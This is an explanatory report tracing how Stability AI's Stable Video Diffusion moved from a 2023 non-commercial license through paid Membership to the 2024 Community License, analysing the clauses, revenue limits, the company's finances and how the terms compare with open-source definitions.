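# Stable Video Diffusion's licensing, from research-only to the Stability AI Community License

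## What did Stability AI release in November 2023, and what could people do with it?

Stable Video Diffusion is an AI model that turns a still image into a short video clip. Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, released it on November 21, 2023. Anyone could download the model, but they could use it only for non-commercial purposes. The company began selling commercial rights that December. In July 2024, it moved the model to the Stability AI Community License, which is free for businesses with annual revenue of up to $1 million.

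Stable Video Diffusion comprises two models, SVD, which generates 14 frames, and SVD-XT, which generates 25, both at 576 by 1024 pixels. According to Stability AI's launch announcement, *Introducing Stable Video Diffusion*, users can set the frame rate between 3 and 30 frames per second. The company describes the clips as four seconds long or less. Users control the content mainly through the starting image, since the models take no text instructions.

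Stability AI reports in its *Stable Video Diffusion Image-to-Video Model Card*, the page that accompanies the download, that training took about 200,000 hours on A100s, Nvidia's data-center chips. Most of the work ran on 384 chips at once, and at that rate 200,000 hours would take about three weeks. The company also reports that human raters preferred the model's video quality to that of two commercial rivals, Runway's Gen-2 and Pika, and refers readers to its research paper, *Stable Video Diffusion* (2023), for details. Stability AI called this "external evaluation", and it hired outside contractors at $12 an hour to judge its models' output. But the study was the company's own, and it compared the products as they stood in late 2023.

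### Why a license matters for a file anyone can copy

Stability AI uploaded the models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, to the file-sharing site Hugging Face. SVD-XT's main file is 9.56 gigabytes. Anyone with the file and a powerful enough graphics card can run the model offline, copy it and alter it. A model with downloadable weights is usually called "open-weight", whatever its license allows.

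Stability AI could not see what people generated with the copies they downloaded or cut off their access, as a company can when it keeps a model on its own servers. It relied instead on a license that set out what people could do with their copies. A license can't stop a file from running, but it can deter people with something to lose, such as a business that a rights holder can sue or a university with a legal office. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects model weights at all. Stability AI's license is broad enough to allow for that doubt. It covers the company's "intellectual property or other rights" and treats any use of the files as acceptance of a contract.

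Many developers add an acceptable use policy, a list of things users must not do with a model. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, explains that developers make the list binding by writing it into a license or terms of service. Klyman counted more than 45 forbidden uses in Stability AI's policy. The policy for Falcon 180B, an open-weight language model from the Technology Innovation Institute, had little beyond bans on harming minors, spreading disinformation and harassing people. Klyman is doubtful about enforcement, especially for open models. No court had tested the use restrictions in one well-known family of AI licenses, and few people police them for a living. Still, Klyman expects clear rules to have some effect without enforcement, because most users are not bad actors.

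### The 2023 research license, clause by clause

The terms for SVD are in Stability AI's *Stable Video Diffusion Non-Commercial Community License Agreement* (2023), a text of about two pages dated November 21. Another Hugging Face user keeps a copy of the full text. The commit history of Stability AI's *stable-video-diffusion-img2vid-xt* (2023), the SVD-XT repository, shows that Stability AI changed the official license file one day after the release. The edited file was 5.92 kilobytes, close to the length of the copy, which suggests but does not prove that the two texts are the same.

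Stability AI gave users a worldwide, royalty-free right to reproduce the model, distribute it and build on it "for purposes other than commercial or production use". The agreement doesn't define that phrase. Selling clips or charging for access is plainly commercial. Engineers use "production" to mean running software in a live service rather than testing it, so a free public website built on SVD was probably prohibited too. Other ordinary cases are unclear from the text, such as whether someone who makes a clip for fun breaks the terms by earning advertising money from it a year later.

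The grant is also "revocable", but the only ground the termination clause gives Stability AI for ending the agreement is a breach by the user. A cautious user would assume that the company could withdraw the license at will, though a court might allow it to do so only after a breach.

**Redistribution.** Anyone who passes on the model, or something built from it, must include a copy of the agreement and a text file with Stability AI's attribution notice. Anyone who has changed the model must describe the change in that file. The new copy stays under the same agreement, so the ban on commercial use also applies to later recipients. For example, Tencent (2024) made StereoCrafter by fine-tuning SVD (training it further on new data), and Tencent's license file refers users to the SVD license in an accompanying notice. Tencent restricted its own contribution to "academic, research and education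 purposes", which is narrower than Stability AI's wording.

The agreement defines a derivative work as a modified model, or any other model "based on or derived from the Model or the Model's output". Clips are not derivative works, so a user can post one without attaching the license, but a new video model trained on such clips falls under Stability AI's terms. Klyman found that Anthropic and Adobe forbid people to train other models on their models' outputs. Stability AI permitted it but put the resulting model under the same non-commercial rule. It is hard to see what would bind someone who collects SVD clips from the web and has never accepted the agreement.

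Under the agreement, derivative works belong to the users who make them rather than to Stability AI. But someone who fine-tunes SVD can't sell the resulting model, because it remains subject to the agreement. The ownership clause doesn't cover the clips the model generates, and nothing else in the agreement establishes who owns them.

The license agreement includes Stability AI's acceptable use policy in whatever form the company provides it "from time to time", so people who downloaded SVD in 2023 accepted rules that the company could later rewrite. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in force since July 2025, expressly covers people who run the weights on their own machines. It bans sexually explicit content, disinformation, and misleading viewers about whether a human made the output. In practice, safeguards differ greatly between hosted and downloaded copies. Stability AI filters inputs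 and outputs on its own site, stablevideo.com, but takes no responsibility for other people's interfaces. Its published code adds a watermark to the output, but only as a default setting.

If a user breaks any term of the license, Stability AI may end it, and the user must then delete the model. A user who sues the company, claiming that the model or its outputs infringe the user's intellectual property, loses the license automatically on the day of filing. For example, a photographer who sues because she believes Stability AI trained SVD on her pictures must stop using it.

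Stability AI supplied the model "as is" and disclaimed any warranty that the software or its output was non-infringing. If a film studio claimed that a generated clip copied its footage, the user could not rely on a warranty from Stability AI. Users must also cover the company's losses when a third party brings a claim over their use of the model in breach of the agreement.

### Was a hobbyist allowed to use it?

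Stability AI described the release in several ways at once, and the descriptions don't agree about who could use it.

| Where the wording appears | Wording | Would it cover a hobbyist? |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, section heading | "Exclusively for Research" | No |
| Announcement, closing section | "open-source models" | Yes, and businesses too |
| License title | "Non-Commercial Community License" | Yes |
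| Notice that must accompany copies | "Research License" | No |
| Early model card | "research purposes only" | Unclear |
| License grant | "other than commercial or production use" | Yes |

The models couldn't be both "open-source" and "exclusively for research", because the Open Source Initiative defines an open-source license as one that lets anyone use the work for any purpose. Reporters still repeated both descriptions. VentureBeat's *Stability AI debuts Stable Video Diffusion models in research preview* describes the models as "available for research purposes only" in one paragraph and "open-sourced" in the next.

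The grant covers animating old family photographs at home for pleasure, since this involves no sale and no live service. The announcement does not cover it, because few people would call it research and Stability AI wrote there that the model was "not intended for real-world or commercial applications at this stage".

The license would normally override a blog post, but its grant also depends on the user's compliance with the "Documentation", which the agreement defines as any written information from Stability AI "related to the Software". That definition is broad enough to include the model card and arguably the announcement. Klyman notes that model cards are not enforceable contracts and that licenses do not generally refer to them, though SVD's license may be an exception. On the strictest reading, the "Documentation" clause makes "research purposes only" a term of the license, and the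 hobbyist is in breach.

That reading is weak because saying a model is "intended" for research describes a purpose and forbids nothing. On the same early model card, Stability AI listed "generation of artworks" and "creative tools" among the possible research areas, which is roughly what hobbyists do. The company also wrote explicit research-only terms when it wanted them. An unofficial copy of its *Researcher Early Access* license, apparently for an image model it had previewed that June, limits use to "your non-commercial research purposes". The SVD terms are broader, and they most likely covered the hobbyist.

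The mismatch mattered more for companies. A film studio's technical team testing SVD to see whether the studio should adopt it would have been doing research in the everyday sense, which fitted the announcement. But the testing would also have had a commercial purpose, and the license excluded commercial purposes without any exception for research. Fifteen days after the SVD license, Stability AI (2023) issued another license, the "Non-Commercial Research Community License Agreement", whose title combined research with non-commercial use.

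### The reasons given at launch

Stability AI said it was holding back commercial use because it wanted feedback "on safety and quality" to refine the model before an "eventual release". It added that this matched its "previous releases in new modalities", meaning new kinds of output such as audio or 3D.

The license did little to help Stability AI collect feedback. It did not require users to report anything, and its terms were not set to expire when the preview ended. The acceptable use policy attached to this research preview may even have hindered safety research. Klyman reports that some open developers leave use restrictions off their research models because such rules can deter red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The 2025 version of Stability AI's policy covers research use and bans "intentional bypassing of product safeguards". If the 2023 version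 had a similar rule, some of the testing the company invited could have breached it.

Stability AI later wrote on the model card that the risk of new unsafe content was minimal because the model starts from an existing picture, and that outside red-teamers largely agreed. This argument leaves out what worries people most about such tools, which is that someone could animate a photograph of a real person without their consent.

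The announcement does not specify which earlier releases it means. The closest precedent is SDXL, though it is an image model and so was not a new modality for the company. In June 2023 Stability AI released SDXL 0.9 for research only, "during a limited period to collect feedback", and planned an open release for mid-July. The full version came slightly late. In *Announcing SDXL 1.0*, Stability AI released the weights under its *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2023), dated July 26, which permits commercial use but forbids a list of harmful uses.

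Stability AI had released SDXL in the same way, with a restricted preview, a request for feedback, and then a wider release. Researchers had to request the SDXL 0.9 weights with an academic email address, whereas the SVD announcement pointed readers to the download. Stability AI gave a target date for SDXL's wider release but described SVD's only as "eventual". SDXL users got free commercial rights about a month after the preview began. Commercial rights to SVD came even sooner, but as part of a paid subscription. In July 2024, Stability AI still had the license file of November 22, 2023 in the official SVD repository, under the label "nc-community".

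## How did commercial use become possible, and what does the Community License allow?

Stability AI first sold commercial rights to Stable Video Diffusion through a subscription called Membership, which it announced on December 14, 2023, 23 days after releasing the model. The subscription covered the company's "core models" for images, video and language, and had three tiers. The Non-Commercial tier was free, for personal use and research. The Professional tier, which cost $20 a month at launch, let creators and startups use the models commercially on their own machines. According to The Decoder, it was for firms with less than $1 million in annual revenue, less than $1 million in institutional funding and fewer than one million active users. Larger companies negotiated a price for the Enterprise tier.

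The 2023 research license stayed in place. Stability AI's *FAQ for Non-Commercial and Professional Memberships* referred free users to the terms on each model's own page, which for SVD meant the non-commercial license. Professional members had a separate contract with the company that added commercial rights. Emad Mostaque, then the chief executive, told VentureBeat (2023) that new users would need a membership even for non-commercial use. But the weights stayed on Hugging Face, and in the FAQ the company invited people to try the models there before getting a membership for commercial use.

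Professional members could build SVD into a product or use it inside their business. They couldn't resell their rights or preinstall the model on new devices such as phones, and customers who received the weights might need a membership of their own. The rights lasted only while members paid, so a member who canceled had to stop selling any product that contained the model at the end of the billing period. This didn't apply to clips, because members owned their outputs and a clip doesn't contain the model.

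That same month, Stability AI began selling access to SVD through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the company's servers. Stability AI reported that the service took an average of 41 seconds to make a two-second video, made up of 25 frames from the model and 24 in-between frames from a separate interpolation program. API customers never received the weights. Membership didn't cover the hosted service, so a business that wanted both had to pay for each.

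In February 2024 Stability AI released SVD 1.1, a version of SVD-XT fine-tuned for steadier motion, and still sold commercial rights separately. VentureBeat's *Stability AI launches SVD 1.1* reported that commercial users needed a membership for this version too, while research use stayed free. A user's copy on Hugging Face from February 5, *stable-video-diffusion-img2vid-xt-1-1*, has a non-commercial license label.

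### The switch in July 2024

The Community License, dated July 5, 2024, put free and commercial use into one document. Stability AI announced in its *License Update* that the license covered "recent Stability AI models", but named only the image model Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The date the license began to apply to SVD has to come from the model's repositories.

A copy of Stability AI's SVD-XT page stored on July 9 still has the non-commercial label. It also lists the old license file, but that file list belongs to a change a user had proposed, so it proves little about the official version. The label evidently follows the official version, because by July 27 it had changed to "stable-video-diffusion-community", even though the copy stored that day also shows a proposed change with the old license file. SVD-XT was therefore still non-commercial on July 9.

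The most likely date of the license change for both SVD and SVD-XT is July 10. The commit history of Stability AI's *stable-video-diffusion-img2vid* repository shows that SVD's new license file, LICENSE.md, was added that day, and Stability AI made the same change in the SVD-XT repository.

The weights did not change. SVD-XT's main file in late 2024 was still the one from the original release, so anyone who downloaded it in November 2023 did not need to download it again to use it under the new terms.

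### What the license allows

In the Community License, Stability AI (2024) sorts uses by their main purpose. Research means "academic or scientific advancement". Non-commercial use is any other use not "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation", such as use by hobbyists or "evaluation and testing". All other uses are commercial, including selling a product built on the model, running it as an online service and using it in a company's internal operations.

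These definitions clear up several doubts about the 2023 license. Hobbyists no longer need to wonder whether they count as researchers. Someone who makes a clip for fun and earns advertising money from it a year later is probably still a non-commercial user, and at worst has to register as a commercial one. A film studio's technical team can cite "evaluation and testing" to justify trying the model.

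All three kinds of use are free, and users may run, copy, distribute and modify the model for any of them. Commercial users must meet two extra conditions.

A commercial user must register with Stability AI. In its announcement, the company described a brief form that asks which models the user is most interested in. A business that doesn't register breaches the license, and Stability AI may end it, though the company has no obvious way to detect the breach.

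The Community License ends if the user and its affiliates together make more than $1 million in annual revenue, including revenue unrelated to SVD. An affiliate is a company that controls the user, that the user controls, or that has the same controlling owner. Control means more than 50% of the votes. For example, an animation studio earning $200,000 a year would be over the limit if a publisher earning $5 million owned 60% of its voting shares. If the publisher owned 40%, its revenue wouldn't count.

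The limit applies to revenue, not profit, so a camera shop that sells $1.2 million of equipment at a thin margin also exceeds it. But Stability AI dropped Membership's limits on funding and user numbers, so the startup with $3 million from investors and no revenue can now use SVD commercially for free.

The license gives no grace period and doesn't define the year over which a business should count its revenue. A business that crosses the $1 million limit must request an Enterprise license, which Stability AI may grant "in its sole discretion". Stability AI writes in the FAQ on its *Select a license* page that declining a new enterprise customer "does not align with our goal" of wide availability. That is reassuring but not a commitment, so a growing company with a product built on SVD would do well to negotiate before it reaches the limit.

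It is less clear what happens to a fine-tune that such a company has made. When the agreement terminates, the user must delete the model and any derivative works, whereas the 2023 license required deleting only the original. However, crossing the revenue limit ends the "licenses" without expressly ending the agreement, so the duty to delete may not arise. Stability AI promised in its announcement that it would never ask users who follow the rules to delete their images or fine-tunes, but only "if this license applies to you". A company that has exceeded the revenue limit may therefore not be able to rely on that promise.

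People who receive SVD as part of a finished product are exempt from the license's commercial section, whatever their revenue. For example, an advertising agency with $5 million in revenue can buy a small developer's video editor that has SVD built in.

**Attribution.** As before, anyone who distributes the model or a derivative work must include the license and a notice file. This requirement now also covers products that use the model or a derivative work. A new rule requires distributors to "prominently display" the words "Powered by Stability AI" on a website, interface, blog post, about page or product documentation. This rule applies to hobbyists who share a fine-tune as well as to businesses. It probably doesn't apply to clips, because a film with an SVD shot uses the model's output, not the model.

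Under the Community License, users own the clips they generate "as between You and Stability AI" and as far as the law allows. The 2023 license had no such clause. The clause means that Stability AI makes no claim to the clips, but it can't create a copyright where the law recognizes none. The company still gives no warranty against infringement claims.

The new license is "revocable", like the old one. Stability AI explains in the FAQ that this means revocable "if you violate its terms", which addresses the concern that it could withdraw the license at will. The company also added a clause choosing California law. Users already lost the license if they sued Stability AI over intellectual property, and they now also lose it if an affiliate sues.

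### Research at organizations above the limit

Read literally, the revenue clause would end research and non-commercial rights as well as commercial ones, because crossing $1 million terminates "any licenses granted to You under this Agreement". Most universities have more than $1 million in revenue, so on this reading their researchers have had no right to use SVD since the switch, although they had one under the 2023 license.

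Stability AI doesn't take that view. It writes in the FAQ that research-only use is free "regardless of the amount of revenue generated by your organization". In the July announcement, it asked for payment only from users who have more than $1 million in revenue and put the models in commercial products or services. In the model card for *Stable Video 4D*, a later model based on SVD, it likewise tells organizations at or above the limit to get an Enterprise license "before commercially using" the model.

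The clause also appears in the commercial section, directly after the registration rule, so "any licenses" could mean any commercial licenses. And since the agreement has no clause stating that its text is the entire agreement, a university could more easily cite the FAQ in its defense. The company's reading would probably prevail, but adding the word "commercial" would have settled the question.

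The FAQ is stricter about research that leads to a product. If a university lab uses SVD in a project whose results a company will sell, the lab must register. It may also need an Enterprise license if either the university or the company earns more than $1 million.

### The ban on "foundational" models

The new license is stricter than the old one about using SVD to build other models. Users may not use the model, its derivative works or its outputs "to create or improve any foundational generative AI model", apart from Stability AI's own models and derivative works. The ban covers research as well as commercial use, whereas the 2023 license let people train non-commercial models on SVD clips.

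The license doesn't define "foundational". Researchers generally use "foundation model" for a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. In its FAQ, Stability AI instead treats a foundational model as a "new" architecture derived from one of its core models. An architecture is a model's design, as distinct from the numbers it learns in training, so the company permits fine-tunes, LoRAs (small add-on files that adjust a model's behavior) and even a "retrain from scratch".

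So a developer could train SVD's design from scratch on clips generated by SVD and comply with the license, while another who trained a new design on the same clips would break it. If the purpose is to stop people using SVD to build competitors, this distinction is odd, because the first model could compete with SVD as directly as the second.

The ban also exempts derivative works, which the license defines to include any model derived from SVD's output. Read literally, that includes a rival model trained on SVD clips, whatever its architecture, so the exemption covers most of what the ban prohibits. A court would probably look for a reading that leaves the ban some effect. Stability AI has stated its view clearly enough in the FAQ that a developer with a new architecture would be unwise to rely on the exemption.

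### Four users under three sets of terms

The table follows four users through the three regimes. It assumes that they run the model themselves and obey the acceptable use policy.

| User | 2023 research license | Membership | Community License |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist animating family photographs | Free, most likely allowed | Free | Free |
| Studio earning $300,000 that sells its clips | Barred | $240 a year, if within the funding and user limits | Free after registering |
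| Firm earning $5 million that sells its clips | Barred | Enterprise tier at a negotiated price | Enterprise license at a negotiated price |
| Developer training a rival video model on SVD clips | Allowed for non-commercial purposes only | No ban in the FAQ's summary of the rules, but the full agreement took precedence | Barred if the architecture is new, on Stability AI's reading |

The small studio gained most. The step that mattered was probably the introduction of membership, which allowed previously prohibited commercial use for $20 a month. The Community License removed that fee in July 2024 but changed little for the $5 million firm. Of the four, only the developer could do something in 2023 that Stability AI now forbids.

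### The terms today

SVD, SVD-XT and SVD 1.1 are all available for commercial use. Stability AI's *Core Models* (2025), which lists the models covered by the company's commercial terms, includes all three. Stability AI may remove models from the list, though it promises to notify users. Because the license uses this list to define which models it covers, removing SVD could make commercial rights to it uncertain even if the license itself did not change.

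The model cards are less consistent. In August 2026, SVD's card still described the model as "intended for research purposes only" in two places, while a note at the top told commercial users to consult Stability AI's licensing page. The company describes SVD-XT as "intended for both non-commercial and commercial usage", and its *Stable Video Diffusion 1.1 Image-to-Video Model Card* has the same wording. The research-only wording on SVD's card looks outdated, since the model's repository has the Community License label and the model is on the Core Models list.

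Still, the Community License, like the 2023 license, requires users to follow Stability AI's documentation. A cautious business could avoid the question by using SVD-XT, as most people seem to do. Hugging Face counted 144,447 downloads of SVD-XT in a month, compared with 26,950 of SVD.

Running the weights is now also the main way to use the model, because Stability AI has closed its hosted services for it. According to Stability AI's *StableVideo.com has been deprecated* (2025), the company shut its web app on April 25, 2025, and pointed users to the API, among other options. It then ended the API on July 24. Stability AI's *How to Access Stable Video Diffusion* now directs users to the license terms and the download.

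Stability AI has not revised the Community License since moving SVD to it. The agreement (Stability AI, 2024) was still on the company's website in late November 2026, dated July 5, 2024, and it differs from the text in SVD-XT's repository only in small details such as missing web addresses. The company also uses the license for new models, including a 2026 audio model with the same $1 million limit, according to The Decoder's *Stability AI launches Stable Audio 3.0*. A separate non-commercial license dated February 20, 2025 (Stability AI, 2025) does not change SVD's terms. The July 2025 version of the acceptable use policy applies to SVD users because the Community License also incorporates updates to the policy.

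## Why did Stability AI change its terms?

Stability AI probably started selling commercial rights to SVD because it was short of money. It probably made those rights free for small businesses because of a dispute over another model, the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Both causes are inferences, because the company explained its licensing only in general when it announced the changes and gave no reason specific to SVD.

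### The company's finances in late 2023

Investors put $101 million into Stability AI in 2022, at a valuation of $1 billion. By October 2023, the month before SVD's release, the company had less than $4 million in cash. It expected costs of $153 million, with $99 million for computing and $54 million for staff, against revenue of $11 million. The October figures come from an internal forecast that Forbes reported on, as cited in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion creator Stability AI fights for survival amid financial turmoil*.

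Stability AI was also behind on its cloud bills. Data Center Dynamics, again drawing on Forbes, reported that the company had underpaid Amazon Web Services by $1 million for July and did not plan to pay the $7 million August bill at the end of October. It owed another $1 million to Google Cloud and $600,000 to CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips.

Reporters with other sources described a similar financial position. *Fresh off an Intel investment, Stability AI looks for buyers* (Bergen and Metz, 2023) reported that the company was spending about $8 million a month on bills and payroll and earning a fraction of that. The forecast implies costs of nearly $13 million a month, and the unpaid bills may explain part of the difference. Even at the lower rate, $4 million would have lasted about two weeks. Intel agreed in October to invest just under $50 million, but Forbes later reported that Stability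 AI had received only $20 million.

On November 29, eight days after SVD's release, Bergen and Metz reported that Stability AI had explored a sale and approached two other AI companies, Cohere and Jasper. Coatue, an investment firm that had co-led the 2022 funding round, had written to management in October to demand that Emad Mostaque resign as chief executive. A Stability AI spokesperson denied that the company was trying to sell itself and said it was focused on "releasing leading models", giving the new video model as an example.

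### Membership as a source of revenue

The company announced Membership two weeks after that article. Until then it had given most of its models away and looked for revenue elsewhere, such as in consumer apps and paid APIs. "For a long time, they were just giving these models away for free," a former employee told Mathews and Garfinkle (2024) in *Inside the $1 billion love affair*. Mostaque later acknowledged that the company began focusing on revenue only in late 2023.

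Stability AI was fairly open about wanting revenue from Membership. It wrote in the announcement that Membership would play "a pivotal role in funding our future research and development". Mostaque told VentureBeat (2023) that the company expected "a solid base of revenue that will grow over time". The company was struggling to pay for computing it had already used, which neither statement mentioned.

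Stability AI also said it was "standardizing" commercial rights. These did need standardizing, since businesses could use the image model SDXL for free but could not use SVD at all. In OpenUK's *A Fireside Chat*, an interview from early 2024, Mostaque said that selling to companies would help Stability AI build more useful models, while small developers and academics would still get open ones. Both reasons are compatible with a need for revenue, and both would have applied equally a year earlier, when the company had more cash and charged nothing.

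The $20 monthly subscriptions alone could not have covered the $142 million difference between forecast costs and revenue. A Professional member paid $240 a year, so that would have taken about 590,000 members. Mostaque told OpenUK that nearly 300,000 developers and creators took part in the company's online community. If all of them had subscribed, their fees would have covered about half the difference. Any large sums had to come from the Enterprise tier, and Mostaque told VentureBeat that the strongest interest came from "funded startups and large companies".

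Data Center Dynamics reported that, in the same October forecast, the company expected to make $139 million in 2024 from reselling computing power, about 98% of its total revenue. That left about $3 million for everything else, including licenses. Stability AI may have introduced membership partly to show investors and possible buyers that customers would pay for the models, though this is a guess.

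If so, the early results were poor. In the first quarter of 2024, while Membership was on sale, the whole company took in less than $5 million and lost more than $30 million, according to figures from The Information cited in The Decoder's *Stability AI gets new CEO and funding*. It owed cloud providers nearly $100 million. Mostaque resigned that March after quarrels with investors and waves of senior departures, according to Metz and Bergen (2024) in *Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny*. Shan Shan Wong and Christian Laforte took over as interim co-chief executives.

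### The dispute over Stable Diffusion 3

Wong and Laforte were in charge when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on June 12, 2024. People could use the weights for free under a non-commercial research license or pay for a Creator License. Based on the terms The Decoder (2024) reported, the Creator License had the same starting price and eligibility limits as Membership's Professional tier.

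The Creator License also capped members at 6,000 images a month. That is about 200 a day, enough for an illustrator but not for a small business running an image generator for its customers. Mostaque had boasted to OpenUK that SDXL Turbo, one of the company's earlier image models, could make 100 images a second, a rate that would reach the monthly cap in one minute. Stability AI also had no way to count images that people made on their own computers, so the cap mainly restricted people who intended to follow it.

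A second complaint arose because the license covered models trained on Stable Diffusion 3's images, as well as modified versions of Stable Diffusion 3 itself. People who fine-tune image models often train them on generated images collected from the web and may not know which model made each one. A few Stable Diffusion 3 images in a large collection could therefore have given Stability AI a claim over the resulting model.

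This was a serious problem for Civitai, a website where people share fine-tuned image models, because it could not check what had gone into every model its users uploaded. In June it temporarily banned models based on Stable Diffusion 3, and models trained on images that Stable Diffusion 3 had generated, because the license was unclear. The ban cut Stable Diffusion 3 off from many hobbyists who would normally have built on it.

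SVD's 2023 license had a similar rule for models trained on its clips, so this complaint would have applied to SVD too. The 6,000-image cap came with the Creator License, so it would not have applied to SVD.

In its July 5 "License Update" post, Stability AI wrote that the license had caused "some confusion and concern in the community" and that it had revised the terms for individual creators and small businesses. It removed the cap on images and made commercial use free for users with less than $1 million in revenue. It kept some control over models trained on outputs through the ban on "foundational" models.

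In the same post, Stability AI conceded that Stable Diffusion 3 Medium had "critical quality issues", mainly with body poses. The company was asking people to accept stricter terms for a model that many of them found disappointing. It needed those people, because fine-tunes and other add-ons were much of what made its models worth using.

Stability AI edited its launch post, *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, on the day it changed the license. The summary at the top of the edited version lists the Community License as the model's license, but a later paragraph still lists the non-commercial one.

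### Could Stability AI take the new license away?

Kent Keirsey, chief executive of Invoke, which makes image-generation software, criticized the new license because Stability AI could terminate it. A company may spend years building a product around a model, so it needs to know that its rights will last. Stability AI answered that only a breach ends the license. It explains in its FAQ that without the power to terminate, it could not "comply with its own legal obligations" or promote safe use of its technology.

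That reply doesn't cover the revenue limit, under which a company can lose its free rights simply by growing.

### New owners with other plans

Ten days before the license changed, Stability AI (2024) announced new investment and a new chief executive, Prem Akkaraju, who had run the visual effects company Weta Digital. Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, became executive chairman. Coatue, which had demanded Mostaque's resignation eight months earlier, invested and took a board seat. The round was reportedly worth $80 million (SiliconANGLE, *Stability AI appoints new CEO and closes funding round reportedly worth $80M*, 2024).

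Akkaraju may not have been responsible for the Community License, despite the timing. Complaints about Stable Diffusion 3 began before he arrived, and Wong and Laforte, who stayed on as senior executives, may have started work on the revision before June 25. The license does roughly match his promise in the announcement to keep releasing open models while serving "large-scale corporations".

The investment did make it easier to drop the $20 fee. Parker named four areas for growth: managed services for developers, custom models for large companies, tools for content creators and consumer apps. Subscriptions for small firms that ran the models themselves were not among them. In December 2024 Akkaraju told Fortune (2024) that the company had no debt and that its business, now focused on its API and on licensing, had seen "triple digit growth". He declined to disclose revenue, so the share of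 that growth that came from licenses is unknown. By August 2026 Stability AI was listing Electronic Arts, Universal Music Group and Warner Music Group among its strategic partners, all with revenue far above the $1 million limit.

### Which explanation fits SVD?

At launch, Stability AI said that the research preview of SVD would lead to a full release. Commercial use was evidently planned from the start, which gives this account some support. In the launch post, the company advertised a forthcoming web tool for uses such as advertising and entertainment, and invited readers to get in touch about "commercial applications". When it added SVD to its API that December, it offered the model to the advertising, television, film and gaming industries and mentioned safety measures and watermarking.

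The preview was supposed to gather feedback on safety and quality, but there is little sign that feedback decided when it ended. Stability AI began selling commercial rights after 23 days, for the same weights it had released in November. It did not report what testers had found, and the improved version, SVD 1.1, came out only in February. A staged release also doesn't explain why commercial use of SVD required a subscription, since SDXL's preview had ended with free commercial rights.

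The need for revenue explains that difference. It may also explain why SVD was initially non-commercial, since Stability AI couldn't easily have sold rights that it had already given away. Mostaque told OpenUK that Stability AI had introduced Membership "in close consultation with researchers and our community". If that is accurate, the company was probably already planning the subscription when it released SVD. The research preview would then also have kept commercial rights available to sell, a purpose the company didn't mention.

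Neither explanation fits the July 2024 change well. Commercial rights to SVD had been on sale for almost seven months, so the preview had already ended, and the weights had not changed. Stability AI also gave up the fees that small businesses had been paying. It may have hoped that free users would grow into Enterprise customers, and it says in the FAQ that it wants to build "a sustainable business by serving enterprise customers". But it could have followed the same strategy in December 2023, when it chose to charge small businesses.

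The Stable Diffusion 3 dispute fits the timing much better. Stability AI most likely changed SVD's license on July 10, five days after the "License Update" post, and used the same general license rather than one written for video. In the post, Stability AI was answering complaints about an image model, but it promised no limits on the number of "images, video, etc." that people could make, so it probably had its video models in mind too.

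Stability AI also had a practical reason to change SVD's terms. If it had kept the old ones, a small studio could have used the company's newest image model for free while paying $20 a month for a video model nearly eight months old. New managers might have fixed this inconsistency even without a dispute, so the change of leadership remains a possible separate cause. An internal plan from before June 12 to make SVD free for small businesses would show that the change did not depend on the dispute, but no such plan has become public.

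## Does this count as open, and how do other video models compare?

Stable Video Diffusion is open-weight but not open-source. The Community License made it free for most people who would want it, but not everyone can use it for every purpose. Some newer video models have open-source licenses. The highest-ranked model with downloadable weights doesn't, and people in the United States and the European Union need special permission to run it.

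### The Open Source Definition

The usual test of whether a software license is open source is the Open Source Definition, a list of ten conditions kept by the Open Source Initiative. Two of the conditions are that a license must not discriminate against any person or group, and must not stop people from using the software in a particular field. The definition gives business as an example.

The Community License fails both conditions. A company with $2 million in revenue can't use SVD on the same terms as a company with $500,000. The acceptable use policy and the ban on building "foundational" models also prohibit some uses for everyone, so removing the revenue limit wouldn't be enough to make the license open source. The license for the image model SDXL has no revenue limit, but it fails too because it forbids a list of harmful uses.

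Stability AI can reasonably say that it follows open-source principles. Most developers can download SVD, study it, alter it and share the result without paying. The company also needs money for research, and charging only larger companies spares the users who are least able to pay.

The objection is that people build on open-source software because they know they will keep their rights if their business succeeds. Suppose two people build a video editor on SVD and a company with $20 million in revenue buys their firm. The buyer's revenue now counts toward the license's revenue limit, so their free license ends with the sale. Under an open-source license, the sale wouldn't affect their right to use the model. The need for funding is a good reason to charge large companies, but it doesn't make the license open source.

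### What the AI definition adds

The Open Source Initiative released a separate definition of open source AI in October 2024. Under this definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share a system, according to InfoQ's *OSI Releases New Definition for Open Source AI* (2024). SVD's revenue limit and use restrictions are therefore a problem under this definition too.

The AI definition also requires developers to describe their training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system", according to All Things Open. The description must include a list of all publicly available data and any data that others could obtain from third parties.

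Developers don't have to publish the data itself. Some people think they should, because otherwise nobody can fully reproduce a model or check it for problems. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* argues that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data, excluding, for example, a model trained on private medical records. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024) calls the data requirements contentious and finds the definition most useful for making clear what is not open-source AI.

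SVD falls short even of the milder requirement. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) rated developers on 100 indicators, with SVD as Stability AI's entry. It found that the company had not disclosed the model's data sources, their copyright status or their licenses. Stanford CRFM (2024), the research center behind the index, reported that information about data copyright and licenses remained "quite opaque" across the industry. But developers prepared their own reports for the index, so Stability AI had an opportunity to provide the missing information.

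The company's research paper explains how it filtered and captioned its video clips, but someone trying to build an equivalent model would also need to know where the clips came from. An open-source license alone would therefore not make SVD open-source AI.

The missing information also matters to businesses, because they bear the risk of infringement claims themselves and can't easily estimate it without knowing what SVD was trained on.

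### New rules for old downloads

The acceptable use policy that Stability AI introduced on July 31, 2025 bans content "relating to sexual intercourse, sexual acts, or sexual violence" and makes no exception for art or education. A filmmaker who downloaded SVD in 2024 to animate drawings for a drama about a rape trial could now be in breach. The policy also bans "extreme gore", which might be a problem for a horror film's effects team.

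The policy also applies to old downloads. The only penalty it lists is loss of access to Stability AI's "products and services", which has little effect on someone who already has the weights, though a breach can also end their license. A court might not enforce a new rule against someone who was never notified of it.

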